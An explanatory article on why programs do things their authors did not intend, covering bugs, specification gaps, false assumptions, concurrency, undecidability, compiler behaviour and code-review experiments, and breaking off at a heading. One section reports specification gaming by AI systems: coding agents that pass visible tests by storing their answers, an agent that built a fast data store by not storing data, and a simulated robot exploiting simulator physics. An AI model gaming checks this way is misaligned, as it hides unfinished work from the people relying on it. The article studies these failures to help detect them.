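# Specification gaming and the gap between what programs are believed to do and what they do

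## What does it mean for a program to do something its author did not intend?

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out exactly. The people who write it, pay for it or depend on it are sometimes wrong about what those instructions will do. Programmers usually call the result a bug. Specification gaming is a more recent term for a related problem, in which a program meets the literal terms of its task without doing what the people who set the task wanted. Both problems matter more now that coding agents (AI models that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input) produce code faster than anyone can review it line by line.

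In everyday speech, "bug" covers nearly any unwelcome behaviour. That is too broad to be very useful here, because a coding error, a badly worded task and a mistaken belief about the outside world need different remedies, and a method that catches one can miss the others.

### Reading, running and testing

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as Java or C. A processor cannot execute that text directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine.

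Someone reading a program's source code can in principle reason about every possible input at once, but only by relying on a mental picture of what each line does. Running the program shows its real behaviour, including behaviour that no reader expected, but only for one particular input on one particular machine.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), a paper on checking software that agents produce, treats a test as an input paired with a test oracle, which is whatever determines whether the observed output is right. The oracle might be a stored answer, an older program that people trust, or a person looking at the screen. The oracle can be mistaken, so a test can pass a wrong program or fail a correct one.

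### Requirement, specification, environment, program

In the 1990s, the software engineering researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a way to classify these errors. They had found that they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood what a requirement was. According to Zave, their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" shows that requirements concern only the environment. For example, a customer who orders a lift controller wants the lift to come and doesn't much care what is on the chip.

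The scheme has four parts. The lift example is from Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*.

| Letter | Name | Meaning | In a lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Requirement | What the people who want the program need to be true in the world | The car stops at the floor where someone pressed the button |
| S | Specification | The written statement of what the program must do, in prose, tests or logic | Switch the motor off when the floor's sensor turns on |
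| W | Environment assumptions | What people take to be true of the hardware, libraries, users or world in which the program runs | The sensor turns on 8.25 inches below the floor; a rising car coasts 8 more inches after the motor stops |
| P | Program | The instructions themselves | The control code |

The controller cannot sense the car's position directly. It can switch a motor and read a sensor, and the physics of the shaft does the rest: the car stops a quarter of an inch short of the floor. Sound development then comes down to two conditions, which Sion and April write as

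S ∧ W ⊨ R

P ⊨ S

The first is "S and W together entail R", meaning that if the program behaves as specified and the world is as assumed, the requirement is met. The second is "P satisfies S". Jackson, who writes E where Sion and April write W, insists on "entail". R must follow from the specification and the assumptions with no further knowledge of the environment, so any extra fact the argument needs belongs in W.

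If both conditions hold and W is true, people get what they wanted. Belief can therefore go wrong in three places:

- **P breaks S.** This is a bug: a defect in the program that makes it break its specification on some input or in some state.
- **S does not capture R.** The program can do everything in the specification and still leave people without what they need. This is a specification gap.
- **W is false.** Suppose the lift's brake wears and the car coasts 10 inches. It now stops 1.75 inches above the floor, and passengers trip, although the code is flawless.

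A failure is a wrong result, crash or hang observed when the program runs. A bug can sit in a program for decades without causing a failure if nobody supplies the input that triggers it, and a failure can occur without a bug, as with the worn brake.

### A bug in full: the midpoint of a binary search

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list. It compares the wanted value with the middle element, throws away the half that cannot contain it, and repeats on what is left, so that about thirty comparisons are enough for a billion elements. The program keeps track of the two ends of the remaining stretch, `low` and `high`, and finds the middle like this:

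`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

Almost anyone would read that line as the average of two numbers. Joshua Bloch, then an engineer at Google, explained in *Extra, Extra* (2006) why it is wrong. He had written the line himself for Java's standard library.

A Java `int` has 32 bits, so it can hold 2³² (4,294,967,296) different values, which are the whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A sum above the top of that range wraps round to the bottom. For example, if `low` is 1,500,000,000 and `high` is 1,600,000,000, both fit, but their sum, 3,100,000,000, does not. Java instead stores 3,100,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,194,967,296. Halving that gives −597,483,648 rather than the correct midpoint, 1,550,000,000. Arrays have no negative positions, so Java stops with an error when the program uses this result as an array index. In C, the same mistake has unpredictable results.

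The bug was old by then. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986) has an equivalent line in a binary search that Bentley both proved correct and tested, and the mistake went unnoticed there for two decades. Bloch's Java version carried it for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Java's public bug tracker, OpenJDK (2004), has a report from 11 May 2004 in which a user searched an array of 1.1 billion bytes, all zero except for a 1 at the very end. The answer should have been 1,099,999,999. The program crashed trying to read position −1,064,671,149. That odd number can be reproduced by hand:

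| Step | low | high | low + high | midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,099,999,999 | 1,099,999,999 | 549,999,999 |
| 2 | 550,000,000 | 1,099,999,999 | 1,649,999,999 | 824,999,999 |
| 3 | 825,000,000 | 1,099,999,999 | 1,924,999,999 | 962,499,999 |
| 4 | 962,500,000 | 1,099,999,999 | 2,062,499,999 | 1,031,249,999 |
| 5 | 1,031,250,000 | 1,099,999,999 | 2,131,249,999 | 1,065,624,999 |
| 6 | 1,065,625,000 | 1,099,999,999 | 2,165,624,999, stored as −2,129,342,297 | −1,064,671,149 |

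The first five midpoints are correct, but the sixth is a nonsensical value. Two days after Bloch's post, a contributor with a Red Hat address ran the same program on GNU's separate Java library and got the same error with the same number (green, 2006, *Arrays.binarySearch broken for large arrays*).

Small tests could not expose the bug. In an array of n elements, neither end of the search range can exceed n − 1, so the sum of the two ends is at most 2(n − 1), which stays in range until the array has more than 2³⁰ elements, about 1.07 billion. Up to that size, the faulty line and a correct one give identical answers on every input. Fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs, would not have helped unless some inputs were larger than that. Even in an array of 1.1 billion distinct values, the bug appears only when the wanted value lies beyond the fifth midpoint in the table,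 in the last thirty-second of the array. The user who filed the 2004 report noted that the bug "can be reproduced rarely".

Testing the repair is awkward for the same reason. In *Big.java*, the test that accompanies the fix, Buchholz (2006) warns that a proper run needs 25 gigabytes of memory. By default the test uses an array of 1,071 elements, where the largest possible sum is 2,140, about a million times too small to overflow, so the old code would also pass.

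A reader could find this bug without running anything, by recognizing that `+` on a Java `int` differs from `+` in arithmetic. A duplicate report, OpenJDK's *Arrays.binarySearch does not work for arrays larger than 1<<30*, argues purely from the code that the sum may overflow, and describes its proposed fix as untested. One safe version is `low + (high - low) / 2`, which in the first example gives 1,500,000,000 + 50,000,000. Bloch's first fix for C was also faulty, because the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined. A reader at Nokia pointed this out, and Bloch corrected the post in February 2008.

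Programmers have argued over whether the algorithm or the integer type is to blame, and Academia Sinica's *a survey of binary search* mentions numerous such discussions. The four letters help a little. Java's language rules fix how an `int` behaves, and users expect the library routine to work on any sorted array, so Bloch's program (P) had a plain bug that broke its specification (S). Bentley's proof is better described as resting on a false assumption (W), because its step about averages holds only if numbers have no upper limit, and the machine's numbers do. The false assumption did no harm in 1986, when, as Bloch says, an array of a billion elements was inconceivable.

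### A specification that leaves something out

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher then at Xerox, gave an example of a specification gap in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a talk to physicians campaigning against nuclear war. He imagines a program that should split a number C into two factors. The specification says that, given C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone writes the program, proves that it meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof is valid because the program always returns 1 and C, and 1 × C = C. The author then amends the specification to rule out 1, and the next program returns −1 and −14.

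Smith's next example makes it harder to blame this on carelessness. The task is to write a contract for a refrigerator such that any object meeting it would be acceptable. Temperature, power use, price and volume are easy enough to specify. But the contract should also exclude a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton, or one that flings projectiles out when the door opens, and the list of such exclusions has no natural end. Human suppliers fill the gaps with common sense, which a program can't do because it has only what somebody wrote down.

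R can also be unclear before anyone writes S. Smith describes a chain in which the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and several steps later a technician programs a response to the difference between two volts and four. The code may do what the technician meant, but whether it does what was wanted depends on whose wishes count, which we can't determine by analysing the code.

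### A false assumption: the moon over Thule

Smith's talk opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen, and the radar was picking up its own signal reflected off it. The officers assessing the threat did not believe the report because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the certainty attached to the warning at 99.9 percent. Accounts differ on whether the people in charge stayed calm or nearly panicked. Scientists had a reliable fix within a few weeks.

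The designers had thought about natural echoes. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study of the warning system, describes a November 1957 requirement that the radars reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but the requirement did not list the moon. The Air Force put the range of the search radars at about 2,500 nautical miles, and the moon is roughly eighty times that far away. Ray dates Thule's initial operational capability to 1 October 1960, so the omission was discovered within days of the station entering service.

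R was to raise an alarm if and only if missiles were coming. S was, roughly, to raise one when echoes of a certain kind arrived, and W included the belief that only missiles produce such echoes. In Smith's reading, the program did not fail in terms of its model of the world, but the model was too simple. A proof that P satisfied S would have succeeded even though the model omitted the moon, which also produces such echoes.

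Thule was a case of a false assumption, not a specification gap, though the two are easy to confuse because engineers usually deal with a false assumption by rewriting the specification. A workable test is whether S would have delivered R if the assumptions had been true. It would have at Thule, but S for the factoring program would not have delivered R whatever the facts about the world.

The share of accidents due to each of these causes is less certain. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, software safety specialist Nancy Leveson wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Jackson is more cautious and attributes some failures, including those of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, to relatively straightforward programming errors.

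### Where specification gaming fits

Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a specification or check without achieving what people intended. Gaming a score or a training reward is usually called reward hacking. In the simplest case, P satisfies S while R stays false, as with Smith's factoring program. Smith's imaginary programmer wrote such a program by accident. A training process, or an agent that revises its code until a check passes, tries many candidates and keeps what scores well, and exploiting a loophole is often the easiest way to score well. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, therefore blame the task description and not the learning algorithm. They add that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss, so careful specification matters more as algorithms improve.

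For coding agents, the check is commonly a set of tests. Sion and April point out that far more programs pass the visible tests, which the builder can run while working, than satisfy the specification S, because tests sample only a small part of the possible inputs. They define an evaluation gap as the probability that a program passes the visible tests minus the probability that it passes held-out tests, which come from the same specification but are never shown to the builder. If 95 percent of an agent's programs pass the visible tests and 70 percent pass the held-out tests, the gap is 0.25. A program that merely stores the answers to the visible tests has gamed the check, and it also has a bug because it violates S on other inputs.

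Other cases clearly fall in the specification gap. According to Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026), a set of conference notes, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica described an agent that built a very fast data store by not storing the data.

Gaming can also exploit a false W. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that slid along the ground with its legs hooked together because its designers had made incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. They write that such assumptions are often about details that "simply never occurred to the designer", just as the moon had not occurred to the designers at Thule. The error at Thule came to light because the moon happened to rise. Training can expose a false assumption without such a coincidence, since any candidate that benefits from it scores higher than the others and is kept.

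## Why does source code not show everything a program will do?

A processor carries out its instructions exactly, but even a tireless reader who skips no lines and knows the programming language thoroughly can't always work out from the source what a program will do. This reader would have caught the overflow in binary search, but would still be wrong about other programs, partly because those programs have too many cases to think through and partly because some of what determines their behaviour isn't in the source.

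### Too many cases to go through one by one

A Java function that takes two `int` values can receive 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ different pairs, or about 18 billion billion. Trying them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years.

A reader can see that `a + b` and `b + a` give the same answer for all 2⁶⁴ pairs of numbers without trying each pair. This holds even when the sum overflows, because the order of the numbers doesn't change the total before it wraps round. One argument covers every case, but this works only when the cases are alike.

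Decisions make them less alike. Here is part of an imaginary shop's checkout, with prices in cents:

```
if (gift)    total = total + 300;
if (express) total = total + 900;
if (member)  total = total * 90 / 100;
```

Each `if` can go two ways, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths through the three lines. Thirty branches whose outcomes can occur in any combination give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, paths. A reader who spent one second on each would need 34 years.

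People read source code one line at a time. In a shop's checkout program, they might see that gift wrap costs $3, express delivery costs $9, and members get 10 percent off. But a member pays $2.70 for gift wrap, because the discount comes last and applies to everything above it. Whether or not the shop intended this, a reader who considers each line alone will miss it, because the effect comes from two lines together. A program with thirty branches has 435 pairs of branches and 4,060 groups of three, and a bug can depend on any number of branches at once. Loops add even more possibilities. A loop of three or four lines with a single two-way branch inside it has 2³⁰ possible paths, about a billion, after thirty turns.

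The number of paths can also make a program look harder to understand than it is. If each of the thirty branches changes its own variable, which nothing else uses, then thirty short checks cover all billion paths. Programmers divide code into small functions with private data largely so that they can check each part separately. A program's difficulty for a reader depends more on how much its parts interact than on how many lines it has.

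### Two threads and one counter

Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that share memory and either take turns or run at the same time. The operating system switches between them at times that depend on whatever else the machine is doing. The source code does not determine the order in which instructions from different threads run unless the programmer adds something to control it.

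Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways, because each order is determined by which ten of the twenty positions go to the first thread. For n threads of k steps, the number is (nk)! / (k!)ⁿ, so three threads of ten steps can interleave in about 5.6 trillion ways, and two threads of a hundred steps in about 10⁵⁹.

One line is enough to cause trouble. Suppose `count` is 0 and two threads each run this once:

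`count = count + 1;`

The machine typically adds 1 to `count` in three steps: it reads `count`, adds 1, and writes the result back. If `count` starts at 0 and two threads each do this once, their steps can run in 20 possible orders. In two of them, one thread finishes before the other starts, and `count` ends at 2. In the other 18, both threads read 0 before either writes, so both write 1 and an increment is lost. These orders are far from equally likely, because a thread usually runs many instructions before the machine switches to another. A program with this bug may therefore count correctly for a long time.

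Such bugs can be hard to remove even after someone has noticed them. Lee (2006), in *The Problem with Threads*, gives the example of a Java class that holds a value and notifies a list of "listeners" whenever the value changes. The obvious version works with one thread. With several, one thread may add a listener while another is going through the list, and Java then raises an error that will probably end the program. The simplest remedy is a lock, which makes other threads wait until the one inside has finished. But a listener may need a second lock, and if the thread that holds the second lock is waiting for the first, both wait forever. A third version copies the list while holding the lock and notifies the listeners after releasing it, roughly like this:

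```
void setValue(int v) {
    List<Listener> copy;
    synchronized (this) { value = v; copy = new ArrayList<>(listeners); }
    for (Listener l : copy) l.changed(v);
}
```

This is still wrong. If thread A sets the value to 1 and thread B then sets it to 2, B may send its notifications before A does. The object then holds 2, but the last value the listeners receive is 1.

More generally, Lee argues that when a piece of code runs alone, a programmer can replace it with any other piece that turns the same starting state into the same final state. For example, `count = count + 2` can replace two copies of `count = count + 1`. But the replacement is no longer safe if a second thread can read `count` between the two increments. A reader therefore can't tell what a function does without knowing about every other thread that might run beside it, including threads in code that nobody has written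 yet.

Lee's group at Berkeley began writing Ptolemy II, a multithreaded Java program, in early 2000. The program went through design reviews, code reviews and tests that covered all of the code. It ran for four years before two threads deadlocked, each waiting for the other, on a machine with two processors.

Lee guessed that most multithreaded programs contain such bugs, and that wider use of threads on multicore processors would make computers nearly unusable. Multicore processors are now standard and computers still work, so that forecast was too gloomy. Finding the lost increment also doesn't require trying all 184,756 orders. Two switches between threads are enough to cause it, as when A reads, B does all three of its steps, and A finishes, and only 20 orders involve at most two switches. In *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues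 describe a tool called Chess that takes over the scheduling and systematically runs a program through its possible orders.

### What no general method can decide

Programs with one thread and no input can be hard too. This one looks for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2:

```
for limit = 3, 4, 5, ... :
    for every a, b, c from 1 to limit and n from 3 to limit:
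        if a^n + b^n == c^n: stop
```

A simple program can try every combination of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and stop if it finds one where aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Every instruction is visible and easy to understand. But nobody knew for certain whether the program would ever stop, given unlimited memory, until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it. The theorem says that no such numbers exist, so the program runs forever.

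Alan Turing had already shown in the 1930s that no single method can answer this question for all programs, a result about what computer scientists call the halting problem. Suppose someone had a function `halts(p, x)` that always told correctly whether program p stops on input x. They could then write:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p): loop forever
    else:           stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and it stops if `halts` predicts that it will loop forever. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so no such function can exist.

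*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended this result from stopping to nearly everything else about a program's behaviour. Under the modern form of Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. "Sorts every list correctly" is such a property, but "contains an `if`" isn't, because it concerns the program's text and can be checked with a simple search.

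The proof turns any such algorithm into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose that `sorts(p)` always decides whether p sorts every list correctly, and that someone wants to know whether program a stops on input i. They write a new program:

```
t(list):
    run a on i and ignore the result
    return the list in sorted order
```

If a stops on i, then t sorts whatever list it receives. If a runs forever on i, t never reaches its second line and sorts nothing. So `sorts(t)` reveals whether a stops on i by examining t's text, without anyone running t. Turing proved that no method can do this for every a and i, so `sorts` can't exist.

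The same construction works for other properties. The second line of t becomes the code of some program that has the property in question. (If a program that never returns already counts as having it, the proof uses the opposite property instead.)

The difficulty remains even when endless loops are ruled out. Rice found that the result still holds if one considers only functions that always return an answer, and even only "primitive recursive" ones, which are roughly those whose loops all have a limit fixed before they start. For example, someone could rewrite the Fermat search as a function that takes a number k, tests the k-th combination of a, b, c and n, and returns yes or no. This function always stops, but whether it ever returns yes is as hard to determine as it was for the original search.

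Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. It doesn't mean, as people sometimes think, that nobody can be sure what any program does. Rice's own paper says, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Wiles's proof settles what one particular program does, and it is easy to see that `return n * n;` computes a square (if the numbers have no upper limit). A method that gives up any one of the three requirements can still be very useful. Java's compiler, for instance, rejects every program whose types don't match, including some that would have run without trouble. Other tools sometimes answer "don't know". Developers can also write in a restricted style, or supply a proof along with the code so that a machine only has to check it.

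The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because they have finite memory. In principle, one could follow a machine until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would show that it was in an endless loop. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this method is rarely practical.

The theorem also applies to AI models that review code, since a model running on a computer is itself an algorithm. These models therefore can't be right about every possible program, but the theorem gives no reason to expect poor results on the programs people write.

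### Checks that the compiler may delete

In all these examples the source at least means what it appears to mean. C is less dependable. The C standard, which is the document that defines the language, leaves the result of certain operations undefined. They include overflowing a signed integer and following a null pointer (an address that points to nothing). If a program does one of these things, the standard permits any behaviour at all. Compilers exploit this freedom to produce faster code, by treating the undefined operations as things that never happen. Consider this function:

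```
int add_fee(int x) {
    if (x + 100 < x) return -1;   /* too large, refuse */
    return x + 100;
}
```

The programmer's idea is that if `x` is near the top of its range, `x + 100` will wrap round to a negative number, which is less than `x`, and the function will refuse. In Java that is exactly what happens. A C compiler may reason differently:

1. Signed overflow is undefined, so the compiler may take it that `x + 100` never overflows.
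2. Without overflow, `x + 100` is always greater than `x`.
3. The condition is therefore always false, and the whole line can go.

The machine then runs only `return x + 100`. The compiler removes the check because the check could matter only in a case the compiler is allowed to ignore.

In *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013) tried six checks of this sort on 12 well-known compilers, and every compiler deleted at least one. The deletions had also grown more common over time. The 2001 version of gcc, a widely used open-source compiler, removed one of the six checks, the 2006 version two, the 2007 version three and the 2013 version five. So recompiling the same source with a newer compiler can remove a check that had worked for years. Turning optimization off isn't a reliable defence, because some compilers deleted checks even at their lowest optimization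 setting.

In a Linux kernel bug made public in 2009, a programmer had made the minor mistake of using a pointer before testing whether it was null. Because following a null pointer is undefined behavior in C, the compiler, gcc, optimized on the assumption that a pointer already used couldn't be null, and removed the test. Attackers could then exploit the bug to gain privileges they should not have had.

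To find out how common such code was, Wang and colleagues built a tool called Stack. It simplifies a program twice, once under the official rules of C and once under rules where numbers wrap round and null is an ordinary address, and flags any code that disappears only under the official rules. Between July 2012 and March 2013, Stack helped find 160 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed. It flagged code in 3,471 (40 percent) of 8,575 packages containing C or C++ code in Debian, a Linux distribution.

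The 40 percent figure counts packages with at least one warning, and no one checked most of those warnings. The researchers did check every warning for Kerberos, a security system, and Postgres, a database. None of the 11 Kerberos warnings were false, and 4 of the 68 Postgres warnings were. Another 26 of the Postgres warnings concerned code that none of the 12 compilers had yet broken. All these numbers describe the software and compilers of 2013.

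Programmers and compiler writers have argued bitterly over whose fault this is. In *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection*, Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2016) distinguish C as the standard defines it from C as the programmer believes it to be. A reader who assumes the second version can study every line carefully and still be wrong about what the program will do. Tools can be wrong in the same way. The 2013 paper notes that KLEE, which generates test cases, treated signed overflow as wrapping around, so the check `x + 100 < x` worked in KLEE even though gcc had discarded it.

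The same source code can also behave differently on different hardware. Dividing −2⁶³ by −1 should give 2⁶³, which is one more than the largest signed 64-bit number. The Postgres developers expected the answer to wrap round, and they placed their overflow check after the division. Wang and colleagues report that a query containing this division caused no problems on a 32-bit Windows system but crashed the server on a 64-bit one, where the processor's division instruction halts the program before it reaches the check. The developers had tried the same division in 2006 and concluded that it "seemed OK", but Wang and colleagues believe that test was run on a 32-bit machine.

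### Decimals and defaults

Java and many other languages leave much less undefined than C does. Their rules can still be surprising, as in this Java loop:

```
double x = 0;
while (x != 1) x = x + 0.1;
```

A loop that starts with the `double` `x` at 0 and adds 0.1 until `x` equals 1 never stops, though it looks as if it will stop after ten turns. A `double` holds a number in binary with 53 significant digits, and 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. The stored value is slightly more than 0.1, and each addition rounds its result. After ten turns `x` is 0.9999999999999999, and after eleven it has passed 1.

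Rounding also means that, unlike in ordinary arithmetic, changing the order of a sum can change the answer. With `double` values, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, because just above 10¹⁶ a `double` can represent only even whole numbers. A program that splits a long sum among several threads may therefore give slightly different totals on different runs, depending on which thread finishes first.

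A reader who knows floating-point arithmetic well can predict all of this from the source. Library defaults are a different matter, since the information is somewhere else. In JavaScript, this line returns 1, 10, 9:

`[1, 9, 10].sort()`

Unless the programmer supplies another rule, `sort` compares items as text, so "10" comes before "9" just as "ab" comes before "b". Someone who doesn't know this default can't discover it from the line of code that calls `sort`.

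Defaults can also change from one machine or version to another. Before Java 18, released in 2022, `new FileReader("names.txt")` read a file using whatever text encoding the machine was set to. Java 18 made UTF-8 the default everywhere. On an older version running on a typical Western European Windows machine, a name saved in UTF-8 as "José" would come out as "JosÃ©". A reader can check the library's documentation, or its source if that is available, but needs the version that will be installed when the program runs, which may not exist yet if the software stays in use for a long time.

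### Source code and machine code

Compilers can alter what a program does even when the source contains nothing undefined. Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues, in *WYSINWYX*, whose title stands for "What You See Is Not What You eXecute", give an example from a login program. The program has finished with a user's password and is about to hand back the memory that held it:

```
memset(password, 0, len);
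free(password);
```

Suppose a C program overwrites a password with zeros so that it won't stay in memory. If nothing in the program ever reads those zeros, an optimizing compiler may remove the line that writes them. The rules of C allow this because the program's results are the same with or without the zeros. But the password then stays in memory, where another bug could expose it. A security review of Windows found a similar problem in 2002.

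Deng and Namjoshi (2016) show that an algorithm can efficiently decide whether this kind of deletion preserves a program's results, but that no algorithm can decide in general whether the deletion has introduced a new leak. They propose an approximate method that is safe but may prevent some harmless deletions.

Cryptographers try to write code that takes the same time to run whatever the secret key is, because differences in timing can reveal the key. C has no way to state this requirement, and a compiler's optimizer may undo their precautions. In *What you get is what you C*, Simon, Chisnall and Anderson describe programmers resorting to complex tricks to control such side effects.

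Other choices are left to the compiler from the start. Suppose `next()` returns 1 the first time a program calls it and 2 the second time:

`printf("%d %d", next(), next());`

The same C source may print "1 2" or "2 1", because C doesn't fix the order in which a program works out a function's arguments. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that a compiler could even use different orders for different functions. Someone with only the source has to allow for every order, but the machine code shows which one the compiler chose.

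They also give a stranger case, in which a function tests a variable that nobody has set:

```
int mystery(int first, int second) {
    int local;                  /* never given a value */
    if (local != 5) return 2;
    return 1;
}
```

From the source alone, `local` could hold any value, so the function might return 1 or 2. In the compiled program, the calling code passes 5 as the first argument and leaves it in a processor register. Microsoft's compiler reserves memory for `local` with an instruction that copies that register into memory, instead of just moving a pointer. `local` therefore always holds 5, and the function always returns 1. The source doesn't show why, and a different compiler could change the result.

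Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that people who want to know what a program does should analyse its machine code. The machine code includes the libraries linked into the program, which source-level tools often replace with hand-written approximations that may contain errors. It also includes any changes made after compilation. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson made the broader point that inspecting a program's source cannot show whether the compiler that translates it is trustworthy.

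Analysing machine code also has serious drawbacks. The names and types that help people follow a program are usually gone, and an address looks the same as any other number, so even working out which parts of memory an instruction can access is a research problem. The results also apply to only one build, because another compiler, or the same compiler with a different setting, can produce different instructions from the same source.

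## How many bugs do people find by reading code?

The overflow bug in binary search was in a textbook for two decades, and anyone who knew how computers add integers could have spotted it. To measure how often people find bugs like that, researchers take a program whose bugs they already know, give it to programmers and count how many bugs each one reports. Most of the programs have been no more than a few hundred lines long, and readers have typically found about half of the bugs. The experiments have had mixed results on whether reading finds more bugs than testing.

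### Two early experiments

Myers (1978), in *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, gave 59 experienced professionals a small program that arranges text into lines. Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, add some details. The program had 63 statements and 15 known bugs. Sixteen people tested it with only the specification and a working copy, and 16 also had the source code. The other 27 worked in teams of three, reading the code separately and then going through it together.

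On average they found a third of the bugs, or about five. The number of bugs found did not differ significantly between the three approaches, but the team readings took the most time per bug.

Myers got the best results from pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings. Pooling could help because each person can find bugs the other misses. If two people each find a third of the bugs, and what one finds has no bearing on what the other finds, together they should find 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or 56 percent. Real pairs will usually gain less, because both people find the easy bugs.

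William Hetzel had compared reading with testing two years earlier, using 39 graduate students and professionals and three programs of 64 to 170 statements. Lott and Rombach report that the readers did worse than the testers. Even the testers noticed only about half of the failures that their own tests produced.

### The professionals who did best by reading

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985; journal version 1987) found the opposite of Hetzel's result among professionals. Many programmers would expect Hetzel's result, because running a program shows what it does. Basili and Selby ran their experiment first with 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland, in two groups, and then with 32 programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation who wrote ground software for satellites and had ten years' experience on average.

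Each person examined three programs, using a different method on each. In functional testing, people designed tests from the specification without seeing the source. In structural testing, they used the source to design tests that would execute every statement, and only then received the specification to check the results. In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of code did without running the program, combined those descriptions into an account of the whole program, and compared that account with the specification.

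One of the programs handled lists of numbers, and its routine for reversing a list shows how the reading method works. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
N = length of the list
I = 1
while I <= N:
    POOL(I) = POOL(N)
    N = N - 1
    I = I + 1
```

This loop copies the back half of the list over the front half instead of reversing the list. The list 1, 2, 3 becomes 3, 2, 3 because the routine overwrites the 1 without saving it first. Someone skimming the code can miss this, because one counter goes up, another comes down and there is a copy in between, as there usually is in a reversal. They will find the mistake if they have to write down what the loop does.

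The professionals' three programs had 9, 7 and 12 bugs, an average of 9.3. Both student groups also worked on a program that plots points on a graph, which had 6 bugs.

| | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals: bugs found per program | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |
| Professionals: bugs found per hour | 3.33 | 1.84 | 1.82 |
| First student group (29 people): bugs found per program | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
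| Second student group (13 people): bugs found per program | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |

Basili and Selby estimated that a professional found 1.24 more bugs per program by reading than by testing, averaged over the two kinds of testing (95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75). The students found about as many bugs by reading as by functional testing.

The conditions did not favour reading. The professionals had mostly used functional testing and believed it was the most effective method. Their training in all three methods lasted four hours. The programs contained no comments, which Basili and Selby describe as a worst case for readers. The table also leaves out the advantage that a reader who finds a bug knows which line it is on, whereas a tester who sees a failure still has to find the cause. NASA's *A comparison of software verification techniques* (1985), an account of the same work,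 concludes that reading detected the most errors at the lowest cost.

Even so, the professionals missed about 40 percent of the bugs when they read code. Across all three methods, they found 50 percent of the bugs but thought they had found 75 percent. Readers judged their own work best, with a correlation of 0.79 between the share of bugs they thought they had found and the share they had actually found. For functional testers, there was no correlation.

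Testing did worse than one might expect partly because it also involves reading. A tester has to choose an input that triggers the bug, then read the output and notice that it is wrong. In the tests Basili and Selby recorded, people's inputs exposed 68 percent of the bugs on average, and people noticed 70 percent of those, which implies that they found about 48 percent of all the bugs. One bug was a misspelling in an error message, "word to long". Most of the testers made the program print the message but didn't report the mistake.

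### Which bugs each method caught

Basili and Selby sorted the 34 bugs in their four programs by type. These are the average shares that people found, with students and professionals taken together:

| Type of bug | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface: a routine makes a wrong assumption about something outside it | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Control: the program takes the wrong path | 43% | 67% | 49% |
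| Computation: a calculation gives the wrong value | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Omission: something is missing from the code (overlaps with the types above) | 56% | 61% | 39% |
| All bugs | 54% | 55% | 41% |

Reading did best on interface bugs, such as this one in the list program. The routine that adds an item to the end of a list increases `LSTEND` by one and stores the item at that position, so `LSTEND` is the number of items. The routine that reports the length returns `LSTEND - 1`, which would be right if `LSTEND` marked the first free position after the last item. As a result, a list with one item has a reported length of 0. Either convention would work if the whole program used it, and neither routine looks wrong by itself. But a reader who writes down what each one does has a good chance of noticing that the two descriptions conflict.

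Functional testing did best on control bugs, such as a faulty condition in an `if`. Structural testing did worse on them, even though it is designed to exercise the program's paths, because executing a statement once shows only what it does with one set of values. Structural testing was also poor at finding omissions, because tests designed to cover the existing code don't reveal missing code. In 44 percent of cases, a structural tester working on a program with omissions found none of them.

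### The students who did worse by reading

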